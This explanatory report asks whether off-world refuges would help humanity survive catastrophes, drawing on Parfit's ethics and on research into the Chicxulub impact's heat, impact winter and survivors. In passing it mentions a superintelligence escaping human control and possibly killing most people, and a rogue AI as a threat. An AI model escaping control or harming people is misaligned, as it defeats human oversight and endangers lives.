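# Would Humanity Survive a Giant Asteroid Impact or a Great-Power War, and What Does That Imply for Refuges in Space?

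## The argument for an off-world refuge and what it depends on

An off-world refuge is a settlement beyond Earth, for example on Mars or the Moon, meant to keep humanity going if people on Earth die out. An Earth refuge is a bunker, island, submarine or isolated community that could serve the same purpose. People want to settle space for other reasons, such as science and commerce, but survival is the reason that should matter even to people with no interest in space.

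All human beings live on Earth, apart from a few astronauts who depend on it for everything, so a single event could kill everyone. A second population would remove that weakness if it were far enough away to escape the event and able to live without Earth. The physicist Stephen Hawking made this case in 2001, when he told the *Daily Telegraph* that he did not expect the human race to last another thousand years unless it spread into space. "There are too many accidents that can befall life on a single planet," he said. The idea's best-known supporter today is Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, who regards a self-sufficient Mars colony as a kind of insurance policy for civilization, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his plans.

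In *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, Nick D and Rob S (2019) describe how a refuge would save civilization. One favored "lifeboats" in space and the other lifeboats on Earth, and they had to agree on a joint text. They call Earth's biosphere a "single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. In their scenario, efforts to prevent a catastrophe and to protect the population at large both fail. A few thousand people survive in a closed settlement that makes its own food, water and air. They preserve what they can of existing knowledge and technology until their numbers have grown enough for civilization to advance again.

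The urgency of building an off-world refuge depends on which catastrophe it is meant to guard against. In the CBS News transcript *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk on putting boots on the moon and Mars*, the interviewer brings up the death of the Sun and asks Musk how to keep followers focused on a disaster three billion years away. The Sun's death is a good reason to leave Earth eventually, but not this century. The case for starting now has to rest on catastrophes that could happen soon, or at any time, such as a nuclear war or a giant asteroid impact.

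### Extinction and collapse

Extinction here means the death of every human being. Collapse means that industrial food, water, power, transport and government fail worldwide but some people survive. People often confuse the two because the same disasters come up in discussions of both. Musk's statements of December 2026 show why the distinction is useful.

On December 1 *Tablet* magazine released an interview in which Musk proposed storing a backup of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. *Резервная копия цивилизации. Маск предложил сохранить знания человечества за пределами Земли* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Musk modeled the idea on Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scholars preserve a galactic empire's knowledge so that society can recover faster after the empire falls. He also cited the Romans, who could build aqueducts, and estimated that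 Europe then spent about 500 years in technological decline. InternetUA calls this a simplification, since crafts and engineering went on developing in parts of Europe and elsewhere. *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (Perfil, 2026) reports that the backup might be tiny text engraved on stone by laser, which can last for millennia without electricity. Musk has announced no launch date or budget. Smaller archives already exist. SpaceX put the *Foundation* trilogy on a quartz disc aboard the car it launched in 2018, and the nonprofit Arch Mission Foundation landed an archive on the Moon in 2024.

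This proposal responds to a fear of collapse. Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) summarizes Musk's worry that a civilization can keep its people and material resources and still slide backward for a long time if it loses the practical knowledge of how to run and repair things. An archive might help with that, but not with extinction, which would leave nobody to read it. Even for collapse, the Moon is an odd place for an archive, because survivors who could fetch an engraved stone from the lunar surface would already have rebuilt rockets, and so most of the industry the stone was meant to help them rebuild. The Arch Mission Foundation also plans archives on Earth, where survivors could reach them on foot.

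Musk sorts the dangers in a similar way. In Antipov's account, he said that a global thermonuclear war could throw civilization back, while an artificial superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) that escaped human control could kill all or most of humanity. He put the chance of such events above zero but gave no estimates. He also said, according to InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026), that if this civilization falls but a core of it remains, there will be another rise. This optimistic view of collapse weakens the case for a refuge against any disaster that leaves such a core. But Musk also worries about timing. He thinks that if humanity misses the present chance to leave Earth, the next one might be several thousand years away, if civilization recovers at all.

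### Why the last one percent might matter most

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for distinguishing a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone from one that kills everyone. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent, and to decide whether the difference between the first two or the last two is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, which accounts for almost all the deaths, but he thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was very much greater.

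Parfit's argument rested on how long the future could be. He wrote that Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If one person in a hundred survived a war and their descendants recovered, the war would be a horror near the start of a very long history, whereas a war that killed everyone would end that history. Parfit thought people with quite different values could agree that extinction would be far worse. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count all the happy lives that would never happen. Others care little about the sum but would regret losing what the sciences, the arts and moral progress could still have become.

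Parfit's comparison applies almost exactly to refuges. A settlement of several thousand people on Mars would save hardly any of the people now alive, but it could turn a catastrophe that kills everyone into one that kills nearly everyone. Its value is that of Parfit's last step, the difference between those two outcomes.

Some philosophers think he gave that step far too much weight. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that making people happy matters morally, but making more happy people is morally neutral. On that view, never being born harms nobody, so the billions who might have lived after the war don't count. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a related conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong when it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist cannot reject anything. She argued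 that extinction could be wrong only because of its effects on the people alive at the time, who would suffer pain, early death and the despair of knowing that nothing comes after.

If they are right, a war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99 percent of people mainly because of the additional deaths, and a refuge is worth roughly the lives of the people inside it. Preventing the war would save billions of lives, so it would be a far better use of money.

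Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) offers a position in between, pointing out that much of what people now care about assumes that others will come after them. A researcher working toward a distant cure for cancer would lose much of the reason to continue if humanity were about to end. Living people therefore have a strong stake in humanity's survival, even without adding up future happiness. That stake doesn't obviously grow with the number of years ahead, though, so it may not support spending as much on a refuge as Parfit's view would.

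Parfit's comparison also depends on a factual assumption. The 99 percent war is so much better than the total one only if the survivors recover. If they dwindled over a few centuries and died out, or lived on forever in small bands with no prospect of anything more, most of what Parfit wanted to save would still be lost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Nick D and Rob S adopt, covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth and also those that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A fair test of refuges therefore has to count a permanent failure to recover as well as extinction.

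### Four chances, multiplied

The gain from a refuge, against any one catastrophe, is the probability that the refuge makes the difference between humanity having a future and not having one. Four things must all go a certain way for that to happen, so the gain is a product:

*gain = chance that the catastrophe happens × chance that everyone outside the refuge dies or never recovers × chance that the refuge survives unaided × chance that its people repopulate*

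Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. A Mars settlement's chance of survival, for example, is its chance given a disaster bad enough to kill everyone on Earth, which may be much lower than its chance in a normal decade.

**The catastrophe happens.** This is the probability that the event occurs after the refuge is built and while it still works. Anything that makes the event less likely also makes the refuge less useful. *Musk's wild new plan to save the world* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes a post from the end of August in which Musk wrote that extremely severe extinction events come every 100 million years or so, and proposed satellites to control Earth's temperature, along with large-scale geo-engineering. If these worked, they would protect people where they already live.

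**Everyone outside dies or never recovers.** For a settlement on Mars, "outside" means the whole of Earth, including submarine crews, Antarctic stations, remote islands and every bunker. If even one group on Earth survives and eventually recovers, humanity would have had a future without the settlement. The refuge matters only if its people live and everyone else either dies, which this report calls the sole-survivor case, or survives for a while but never recovers. Experts disagree about which catastrophes could have either effect. Musk spoke of nuclear war as a setback, whereas in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed nuclear conflict among the threats that could end the human species, as Antipov notes.

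The refuge must be self-sufficient, meaning able to survive and reproduce indefinitely with no deliveries from outside. Space stations, Antarctic bases and nuclear submarines are remote, but they all depend on supplies from elsewhere. Biosphere 2, a closed structure in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993, came closer to self-sufficiency. Nick D and Rob S recount that over 16 months the oxygen in its air fell from 20.9 percent to 14.5 percent, because bacteria were feeding on the unusually rich soil. Crew members had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic. Staff outside pumped in liquid oxygen, but no one could do that if the only survivors were inside the refuge.

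The refuge must also escape the disaster, so it offers less protection against correlated risks, which strike several groups together. Distance protects people well from an asteroid or a famine, but much less from a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably send signals or spacecraft wherever they had gone. Musk thinks such a superintelligence could kill everyone. Nick D and Rob S are more hopeful, and count a rogue AI among the few threats that people off-world might escape but people in lifeboats on Earth would not.

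A refuge can also fail because its sponsors lose interest before any catastrophe happens. The advocate of Earth lifeboats acknowledges that a space colony would be harder to abandon, since a government can close a shelter in Arizona in one budget round, while bringing thousands of colonists home would cost billions over several years. This advantage holds only if the sponsors keep sending supplies to a colony that still needs them.

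**Its people repopulate.** The survivors must have enough children who grow up healthy and have children of their own, generation after generation. A settlement that left no descendants would postpone extinction by only a lifetime. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX's Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* emphasizes that nobody has tested whether people can repopulate on another planet.

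Because the four chances multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a near-zero value for another. A thriving city on Mars adds almost nothing against a catastrophe that leaves fishing villages alive in New Zealand, if the villagers' descendants would recover. Even if a catastrophe is certain to kill everyone on Earth, a colony is no refuge if it will die when its last imported water pump wears out. Supporters therefore have to show more than that an asteroid impact or a nuclear war would be appalling. But critics cannot refute the case by showing that one particular disaster would leave survivors, because the gains from different catastrophes add up. The case holds if all four chances are substantial for even one reasonably likely catastrophe.

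Under Parfit's weighting, someone who believes that a billion years of history are at stake may reasonably think a tiny improvement in the odds of survival justifies a huge expense. But the same stakes apply to everything else that lowers the risk of extinction, from asteroid telescopes to shelters on Earth. A large enough future would make all of them seem worth the money, so its size doesn't help in choosing between them.

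## What the Chicxulub impact did and which animals survived

A giant asteroid impact has the best physical record of any catastrophe that might leave a refuge as the only inhabited place, because one has already happened. Impacts that large are very rare, but the Chicxulub asteroid struck Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula 66 million years ago and ended the age of the dinosaurs. Its debris still lies in a thin layer of rock around the world, called the K-Pg boundary because it separates the Cretaceous period from the Paleogene. Fossils just below and just above the layer show which species were alive before the impact and which survived it.

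The asteroid was 10 to 15 km across and left a crater about 200 km wide, according to Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*. Volcanoes in India were also erupting at the time, forming the lava fields known as the Deccan Traps, and some researchers have blamed them for the extinction. O'Connor, Jerrett and colleagues (2024), in *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*, tested this with fossil peat from North Dakota and Colorado. Bacteria in peat alter the fats in their membranes as the temperature changes, so the preserved fats can be used to estimate past temperatures. They show that temperatures fell by 2 to 5 °C in a cold spell that began about 30,000 years before the impact and lasted no more than 10,000 years. Temperatures had recovered well before the extinction, so volcanic cooling is unlikely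 to have been its main cause on land.

### The first hours

The impact vaporized more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material, most of it rock, according to Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid also created a dust cloud that insulated Earth*. The vapor expanded in a plume above the atmosphere, and as it cooled, some of it condensed into spherules, droplets of rock about a quarter of a millimeter wide. These spread around the planet and fell back at several kilometers per second. A gram of rock arriving at 8 km per second carries about 32 kilojoules, more than seven times the energy in a gram of TNT. Air resistance turned that energy into heat, which the upper atmosphere radiated like a grill element.

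Older calculations suggested that this heat could kill thin-skinned animals in the open but could not set forests alight, so many researchers stopped considering it the main cause of the extinction. Brandon Johnson, a planetary scientist at Purdue University, and three colleagues revived the idea in July 2026. Their argument starts from a layer of extremely fine dust that other researchers described in 2023, according to the American Geophysical Union's release *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs' world on fire* (2026). Johnson's team thinks this dust came from rock vapor that never condensed into spherules.

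The grains were about 2.5 micrometers wide, a hundredth of the width of a spherule. Alexandria Johnson, the team's cloud specialist, calculated how much heat could escape upward through a worldwide layer of them. The share was 10⁻²⁸⁶, effectively zero, according to Physics World's *'Lid' of asteroid dust smothered and burned the dinosaurs, say scientists*. The heat went down instead, and the team calculated that the surface received 3.5 times as much heating as the falling droplets alone would have caused. An exposed animal would have received about 17 times the dose that is certain to kill a human. Grass, lichen and pine needles would have caught fire, and perhaps wood as well. Anything that could not get underground or underwater would have died within an hour or two.

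The evidence for wildfires is geographically limited. Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza, a paleontologist at University College London who took no part in the study, told AGU that a record of completely global wildfires may eventually turn up, but "We just don't have it so far." The best evidence of fire comes from North America, and some of it is very good. *Timing and causes of forest fire at the K–Pg boundary* (Santa Catharina, Kneller and colleagues, 2022) describes fossil tree trunks up to 1.5 meters thick in Baja California, about 2,500 km from the crater, with charcoal on the outside and sound wood inside. Shaking from the impact had set off landslides and a tsunami, which swept the trees into deep water, so they must have charred before the wave arrived, tens of minutes after the impact at most. The charcoal formed at temperatures between 395 and 1,022 °C. But these trees cannot show whether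 forests burned on the far side of the planet, 20,000 km from the crater.

Soot is more widespread and appears in boundary rocks across the globe, though wind can carry it far from its source. In *Evidence for the origins of soot emissions*, Hu, Tabor and colleagues (2025) simulated several ways soot and charcoal might have entered the air, including smoke from the impact site alone, and only widespread fires matched the deposits. This answers part of the objection by supporting fires over a large area, but it doesn't establish that the heat was deadly everywhere, since fires can spread from a few hot regions or start later in dead vegetation.

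The dust could have acted as a lid only if it was overhead while the spherules were still falling. In an earlier simulation by a different team, which treated the dust as pulverized bedrock, it took a few days to circle the planet, according to Live Science's *Dust from the dino-killing impact ushered in years of global darkness*. Johnson's result requires the expanding vapor to have carried the dust around the world much faster. He argues that the plume was massive enough to do this, and hopes to run three-dimensional simulations to see whether the vapor spreads that way. Until then, it seems safer to say that the heat was deadly over much of the Americas than that it was deadly worldwide.

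### Two years of darkness

Whatever the heat did, an impact winter followed, a period of darkness and cold in which dust, soot and sulfur in the upper air blocked the Sun. In *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2023) tried to measure its main cause directly, using the same North Dakota layer that later interested Johnson.

They sampled the top millimeter or so of the boundary deposit, which they interpret as the last dust to settle out of the air. They sized the grains by laser diffraction, which works because small particles scatter light at wider angles than large ones. The grains measured roughly 0.8 to 8 micrometers, finer than most previous climate models had assumed. Finer dust stays in the air much longer because the speed at which a small grain falls is roughly proportional to the square of its width. A 2-micrometer grain takes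 about a hundred times as long to fall as a 20-micrometer one.

The team then added about two trillion tonnes of this fine dust to a climate model. The dust stayed aloft for up to 15 years and cooled Earth's surface by as much as 15 °C on average. The blackout was shorter, lasting nearly 1.7 years according to *Fine silicate dust from Chicxulub crater excavation shuts down photosynthesis* (Claeys, Senel and colleagues, 2024). Photosynthesis then first returned to its former level during a southern summer, so the Southern Hemisphere may have had fresh plant growth before the north did.

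Plants and algae are the base of nearly every food chain, so a 20-month halt in photosynthesis would have starved leaf-eating animals and the predators that ate them. Cold and drought would have slowed the recovery even after the light returned.

### Sulfur, soot or dust

Researchers agree much more about the darkness after the impact than about whether sulfur, soot or dust caused it. Sulfur gases turn into droplets that reflect sunlight, which cools the surface but still lets a fair amount of light through. Soot absorbs light. Dust can reflect or absorb it, and how well it does either depends on how fine the dust is and how long it stays in the air.

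*Causes and climatic consequences of the impact winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (2020), by University of Connecticut geoscientist Clay Tabor and colleagues, modeled the effects of soot, sulfur and dust. Each could cause severe cold and drought, but only soot from firestorms could reduce light below the level photosynthesis needs. With soot, photosynthesis fell below 1 percent of normal for well over a year, according to *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020), a news report on the work, while dust settled too soon to have the same effect. Senel's team, by contrast, found a long blackout only in the simulation with silicate dust.

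Grain size probably explains much of this disagreement, since finer dust stays up longer. If so, the answer depends heavily on the North Dakota measurements. Researchers have since found a second layer of fine dust in the Raton Basin, on the border of Colorado and New Mexico (Waldek 2026, *Dinosaur-killing asteroid may have caused firestorms*). Similar measurements from Europe, Asia or the Southern Hemisphere would be even more useful.

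The case for sulfur has weakened. Until recently, the most trusted estimate of the sulfur released was 325 billion tonnes, give or take 130 billion, based on computer simulations of the impact. Rodiouchkina and colleagues, who include several members of Senel's team, estimated the amount from the fallout instead. The sulfur-rich rocks under Yucatán have a distinctive ratio of two sulfur isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses). They looked for sulfur with that ratio at five sites that were on land at the time, subtracted the normal background, and multiplied the remainder by Earth's surface area.

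The estimate was 67 billion tonnes of sulfur, give or take 39 billion, or about 130 grams per square meter of the planet. That is about a fifth of the older figure. The five sites gave fairly similar totals, between 48 and 104 billion tonnes, which gives some support for the estimate. But they are all in North America, and the calculation assumes that sulfur fell evenly everywhere. Senel's model had attributed most of the initial cooling to sulfur, so if the new figure is right, the first years were less cold than earlier models estimated. The group thinks this milder cold gave many species a "survival window."

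Researchers also disagree about where the soot came from. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016), in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, argued that the asteroid hit oil-rich rock, and that the resulting soot brought severe cold to middle and high latitudes and drought with milder cooling nearer the equator. Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, argued that wildfire smoke does not reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, so soot from the burning rock mattered most and the extinction depended on where the asteroid landed. On that account, an equally large asteroid landing elsewhere might have done far less damage. Hu and colleagues' simulations count against the idea that the impact site supplied most of the soot. They also found that the climate responded in much the same way wherever the soot came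 from, so the dispute matters more for predicting the effects of other impacts than for explaining this one.

Darkness and cold arrived together, so it's hard to tell from fossils which of them caused the extinctions. Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, used an ocean model to separate their effects. They started with 112 types of plankton, the small drifting organisms that feed the rest of the sea. The types differed in size and way of feeding, and 99 of them survived normal Cretaceous conditions in the model. The researchers then simulated a century of post-impact conditions. The sea surface cooled from 26.4 °C to 12.3 °C within three years, the growth of new plant matter fell by 99.5 percent, and 78 percent of the plankton types died out.

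Next they reran the simulation, leaving out one effect of the impact at a time. With the sea at its normal temperature but the light still dimmed, extinction was much the same. With normal light and a cold sea, most types survived, except in places such as the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific. Extra carbon dioxide made almost no difference. This is good evidence that hunger killed more sea life than cold did, though the model leaves out some things that might matter, including the direct effect of acid water on shells. It also takes its dimming from Senel's simulation, which combined dust, soot and sulfur, so it can't show which of them blocked the light.

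### Which animals lived

About three quarters of all species in the fossil record died out, including every dinosaur except some birds. The survivors had to get through possibly a few hours of heat, and then a year or two with almost no fresh food. Several traits helped with one or both.

**Shelter.** Douglas Robertson and colleagues argued in *Survival in the First Hours of the Cenozoic* (2004) that the land animals that survived were those that could have been underground or in water when the heat arrived. A few centimeters of soil is enough to block a short burst of heat radiation. The survival of small mammals, turtles and crocodilians fits this explanation. However, Robertson is also one of Johnson's co-authors, so the two studies are not fully independent. Fossils also don't show where any animal was that day, so its location has to be inferred from the habits of its relatives.

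**Fresh water.** Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky (1992) sorted the fossil vertebrates of eastern Montana by habitat and found that about 90 percent of freshwater species survived, against about 12 percent of land species. Water protects against heat, but food probably mattered too. Streams carry dead leaves, rotting wood and the insects that feed on them, so there is still food after the plants have died. Many freshwater animals can also survive a winter under ice with little oxygen, which would have helped them through an impact winter.

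In *Detritus Feeding as a Buffer to Extinction at the End of the Cretaceous* (1986), Sheehan and Thor Hansen proposed that, in general, animals that depended on living plants starved, along with their predators, while those in food chains based on dead material had a reserve to draw on. The same pattern appears at sea. Ying and colleagues point out that all the surviving foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells) and nannoplankton (chalky algae) had more than one way to get energy. Some ate debris, and some could both photosynthesize and hunt.

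Derek Larson, Caleb Brown and David Evans (2016) measured more than 3,000 teeth from small bird-like dinosaurs and found no sign that these animals were declining before the impact. To explain why they died out while some of their close relatives, the ancestors of modern birds, survived, the researchers inferred ancestral diets from those of living birds. They concluded that the ancestors of modern birds probably included beaked seed-eaters. Seeds last for years in the soil, so these birds could have kept eating after leaves and fruit were gone. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on reconstructed diets, because no one has found seeds in the stomach of a bird that lived through the impact.

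Dormancy, as a seed or cyst or in hibernation, cuts an organism's needs to almost nothing. In the Royal Observatory of Belgium's *Dust played a major role in dinosaur demise*, Johan Vellekoop, one of Senel's co-authors, says that species able to go dormant generally survived better, as did animals with flexible diets. Sofia Ribeiro and colleagues (2011) grew plankton from cysts that had lain in the mud of a Swedish fjord for about a century, far longer than the impact's blackout, which lasted less than two years.

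**Small bodies.** Large animals each need more food than small ones and have smaller populations, so a famine wipes them out sooner. Nicholas Longrich, Bhart-Anjan Bhullar and Jacques Gauthier (2012) found that 83 percent of lizard and snake species in North America died out, and that smaller species were more likely to survive. Ying's team applied the same idea in its ocean model, counting a type of plankton as extinct once its total mass fell below that of one individual, so the limit was higher for larger plankton. When the team gave every type the same limit, the model no longer matched the fossils.

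Smaller species did not always fare better, however. Larger diatoms (algae with glassy shells) survived the impact while smaller nannoplankton died, probably because the diatoms could live on less light. Some crocodilians that survived were much larger than any surviving mammal. They are cold-blooded and can go for months without eating. Survival seems to depend on how much energy an animal needs relative to how much it can still find, and body size is a rough guide only to how much it needs.

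The traits also overlap so much that it is hard to tell which ones helped animals survive. A small mammal in a burrow is sheltered, may hibernate, and probably eats insects that live on dead wood. Any of these traits, including its size, might have saved it. We therefore can't tell from the pattern of survival whether heat or hunger killed more land animals, because a burrow with insects in it would have helped an animal survive either.

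### What a species' extinction shows about its populations

The figure of three quarters counts extinct species, and it is a poor guide to how many animals died. The quarter of species that survived could easily have lost well over 99 percent of their members. If only a thousand mice out of a billion lived and bred, the same kind of mouse would appear in the fossils above and below the boundary, and the species would count as a survivor.

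An extinct species is more informative, because all its populations must have died out, even those in the most sheltered places. But fossils usually can't show how quickly that happened. A single seabed sample often mixes several thousand years of deposits, so a group that survived for 300 years would look the same as one that died on the first day. The last known fossil of a rare species is also likely to be older than its last living member, because most animals never fossilize. Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed this out in 1982, and paleontologists have had to allow for it since.

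How widely a species had spread greatly affected its chance of survival. Longrich, Jasmine Scriberas and Matthew Wills (2016) found that only four of 59 mammal species in their North American sample survived the boundary, and that common, widespread species did best. Part of the reason may be that having more populations makes it more likely that at least one survives. Suppose each population has an independent 1 percent chance of surviving. A species with one population then has a 99 percent chance of extinction. With 100 populations, that chance falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and with 1,000 it falls to about 0.004 percent.

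Those numbers are too optimistic, because they assume that each population's fate is independent, whereas a worldwide blackout starves them all at once. If the dark lasts longer than any member of a species can go without food, the species dies out however many populations it has. Being spread out helps to the extent that conditions differ between places, for instance in how much heat arrived, how soon the light returned, or whether there was a river full of rotting leaves nearby. People are large and warm-blooded and live above ground, which is a poor combination for surviving such an impact, but they also live on nearly all the world's land and are unusually good at storing food.

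## Whether people would survive an impact of that size

If an asteroid of that size struck today, people would face the same few hours of heat and the same two years or so without new plant growth. Those best placed to survive the heat would often be badly placed to survive the loss of plant growth, and vice versa. City dwellers have basements and metro tunnels but only a few days' food nearby. Hunters and subsistence farmers know how to live without shops, but most would be outdoors or under thatch when the heat began.

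### The first hours

If Brandon Johnson's team is right, the heat would kill anyone in the open almost anywhere on Earth, but it would be fairly easy to shelter from. Any opaque surface blocks radiant heat, and the heat soaks only about 10 cm into concrete in two hours, so a basement with a thick concrete ceiling would stay cool throughout. Many people would already be under some kind of roof. Neil Klepeis and colleagues (2001) found that Americans spent 87 percent of their time inside buildings. Debris would take at least 40 minutes to reach the far side of the planet, long enough for a government there to send people below ground if it understood quickly what was coming.

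The fires would be harder to escape. Wooden houses would burn, and heat through the windows of concrete ones could set curtains and furniture alight. In the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943, thousands of people died in basements beneath burning buildings, many of them from carbon monoxide, while most people in the city's purpose-built concrete bunkers survived. Few cities outside Switzerland have enough bunkers of that kind. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) cites a count of 300,000 communal shelters in Switzerland, with room for the whole population and food for four and a half months.

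Metro tunnels would shield many people from the heat. Passengers make more than 50 billion metro trips a year, so if a trip takes half an hour, about three million people are riding at an average moment, many of them underground. Smoke might still reach them, and the exits would lead into burning streets. Miners would have less fuel burning above them, but they depend on powered fans for air and often on powered hoists to get out. Submarine crews would have the best chance of surviving the first day because they have their own air supply and deep water overhead. American nuclear submarines carry more than 100 people each and can stay submerged for over 90 days, according to US Navy figures that Beckstead cites.

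Survival would also depend on location. The heat may have been weaker far from the crater, and Antarctic stations have no forests around them to burn. Thick cloud might also have shielded some places, according to the planetary scientist Clark Chapman in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* (2002). But Chapman, drawing mainly on a 1997 review by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon and colleagues, also lists earthquakes that would do modest to moderate damage worldwide and tsunamis that would flood most shorelines to about 100 km inland.

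The dust would harm people more slowly. Its grains were the size of the wildfire smoke particles that get into the lungs and bloodstream. Alexandria Johnson, the cloud specialist on the heat study, told Purdue University that animals that survived the heat probably suffered lasting health effects.

### Two years without harvests

In the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022), Toon estimates that after the Chicxulub impact the ground received about as much light as on a moonless night. People can work by lamplight, and they can live with severe cold, as Siberians do every winter, if they have fuel, warm clothes and food. A 15 °C fall in the global average temperature would kill many people who had none of these, particularly in the tropics, but hunger would be the most widespread danger.

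Carl Shulman, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a rough estimate in Reflective Disequilibrium's *What to eat during impact winter?* (2012). He put the world's grain stocks at about 80 days of consumption. The Chicxulub blackout probably lasted about 600 days, and harvests would have taken longer to return. But how long the grain would last depends on the amount per survivor. If the heat killed 99.9 percent of people and fires destroyed 99 percent of the grain, each remaining person would have ten times the present share, enough for about 800 days.

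That calculation is too optimistic, because much of the grain would be far from the survivors, with the roads blocked, and some people would seize more than they needed. Still, it shows that a deadlier first day would not necessarily make the following years harder for those still alive. Later sections cover other food sources.

Shelters built for nuclear war would run out of food before the blackout ended. The Swiss stocks would last less than a quarter of the blackout and a submarine's perhaps a sixth, so the people best protected from the heat would have to leave and search for food in the dark, in a burned, frozen landscape. A few private shelters hold more. Beckstead quotes one American builder that advertises models able to support people for up to five years and estimates that 10,000 people have access to its shelters.

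### Would anyone be left?

One reason to think some people would survive is that there are so many of them. Charles Marshall and colleagues (2021) estimated that only about 20,000 adult *Tyrannosaurus rex* were alive at any one time. If one in 100,000 had survived the impact, the species would probably have died out immediately. The same survival rate today would leave more than 80,000 people, spread over every continent. About 80,000 would also be left if the heat killed 99 percent of people and hunger, cold and violence then killed 99.9 percent of the rest.

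People also have advantages the dinosaurs lacked, such as being able to make fire and clothing, preserve food, and tell each other what is happening. Most importantly, they might know about the impact years in advance. Chapman notes that with a decade's warning people could grow and store enough food to outlast the darkness, and they could also dig and stock shelters, which would remove much of the danger of the first day.

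Fossils give one reason to think nobody would survive. Almost no land animals heavier than about 25 kg survived, apart from cold-blooded ones such as crocodilians, and an adult human weighs more than twice that and needs to eat nearly every day. The survival rates above might also be far too high, because the darkness would reach every group at once. Chapman argues that the separate effects would make each other worse. For example, the sea would keep coasts warmer than the interior, but tsunamis would strike the coasts. He also points out that countries recovering from the Second World War had help from less damaged places, and no such places would exist after an impact of this size.

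Johnson's heat result strengthens this case, because some of the best-known arguments for survival assumed a milder first day. Beckstead wrote that many people would survive the immediate effects of an asteroid and treated the impact as a food crisis. Shulman's list of emergency foods included livestock and the termites that eat dead, unburned forests, but worldwide fires would make both scarcer. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a catastrophe that kills 99.99 percent of people and brings a severe nuclear or impact winter. It concludes that extinction is fairly unlikely, because hundreds of thousands of the 800,000 survivors could live on leftover food until they learned to farm and fish again. Such estimates would need to be redone if the fires also burned much of that food.

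The new result doesn't settle the question, because even scientists who already believed in worldwide fires disagreed about it. Toon told Popular Science's *How Big Would A Meteorite Have To Be* (2015) that a repeat of Chicxulub would kill billions but that a few people would probably live, "Probably some fishermen in Costa Rica," who hid near the sea when the fires started. Fishermen are an odd example, since his own review describes tsunamis and fish would become scarce once the plankton died, but he was right that water protects against heat.

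Chapman thought it certain that "the human species would be rendered extinct". Yet he also explained how some animal species could have survived with 99.99999 percent of their members dead, thanks to a few lucky groups, such as a herd beside a hot spring in a cave on a high island. The same death rate today would leave about 800 people. His reasoning seems to support a very small number of survivors better than none, though 800 scattered people might not be able to find each other and have children.

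Shulman thought humanity would survive even a severe disruption of the food supply, "despite terrible quantities of death and misery." He acknowledged that social collapse and fighting could leave people far short of what food stocks made possible. Mark Boslough, a physicist who has modeled asteroid explosions, is less certain. In *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known* (2016), he writes that nobody understands all the ways an impact does damage well enough to say whether it would take a 5 km asteroid or a 10 km one to wipe out the human race.

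These are informed guesses, with very little formal modeling behind them. Shulman remarked in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) that researchers estimate the chance of an impact but rarely the chance that it would cause extinction. Some models estimate casualties from direct effects. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017), for instance, calculates the heat that people would receive from an impact's fireball, and warns that even this figure could be well off. There seems to be no model that estimates how many people would survive both the heat and the famine.

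Jean-Marc Salotti of the University of Bordeaux wrote one of the few papers specifically on extinction, *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* (2022). Citing earlier work, he says that safe places would remain after a 10 km impact, and he concentrates on asteroids about 100 km wide, which would carry roughly a thousand times the energy. An impact of that size would surround the planet with hot rock vapor, boil off the upper ocean and leave no safe place on Earth. Toon's estimate of the size needed to kill everyone, 60 miles, is almost the same, though the two men draw on much of the same research.

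It seems more likely than not that some people would survive a second Chicxulub, even without warning. For everyone to die, the heat, fires and hunger would have to kill even the best-sheltered and best-supplied people, and among eight billion people, a great many have better shelter or supplies than is typical. But the number of survivors could be anywhere from hundreds to many millions, and at the low end humanity would be dangerously close to extinction.

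### How likely it is

Objects about 10 km wide hit Earth roughly once every 100 million years. Chapman and Boslough both give that rate, as does Shulman, who says "one in a million centuries" in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. This is a long-run average, and astronomers can estimate the risk for the next century more accurately by finding the asteroids and calculating their paths.

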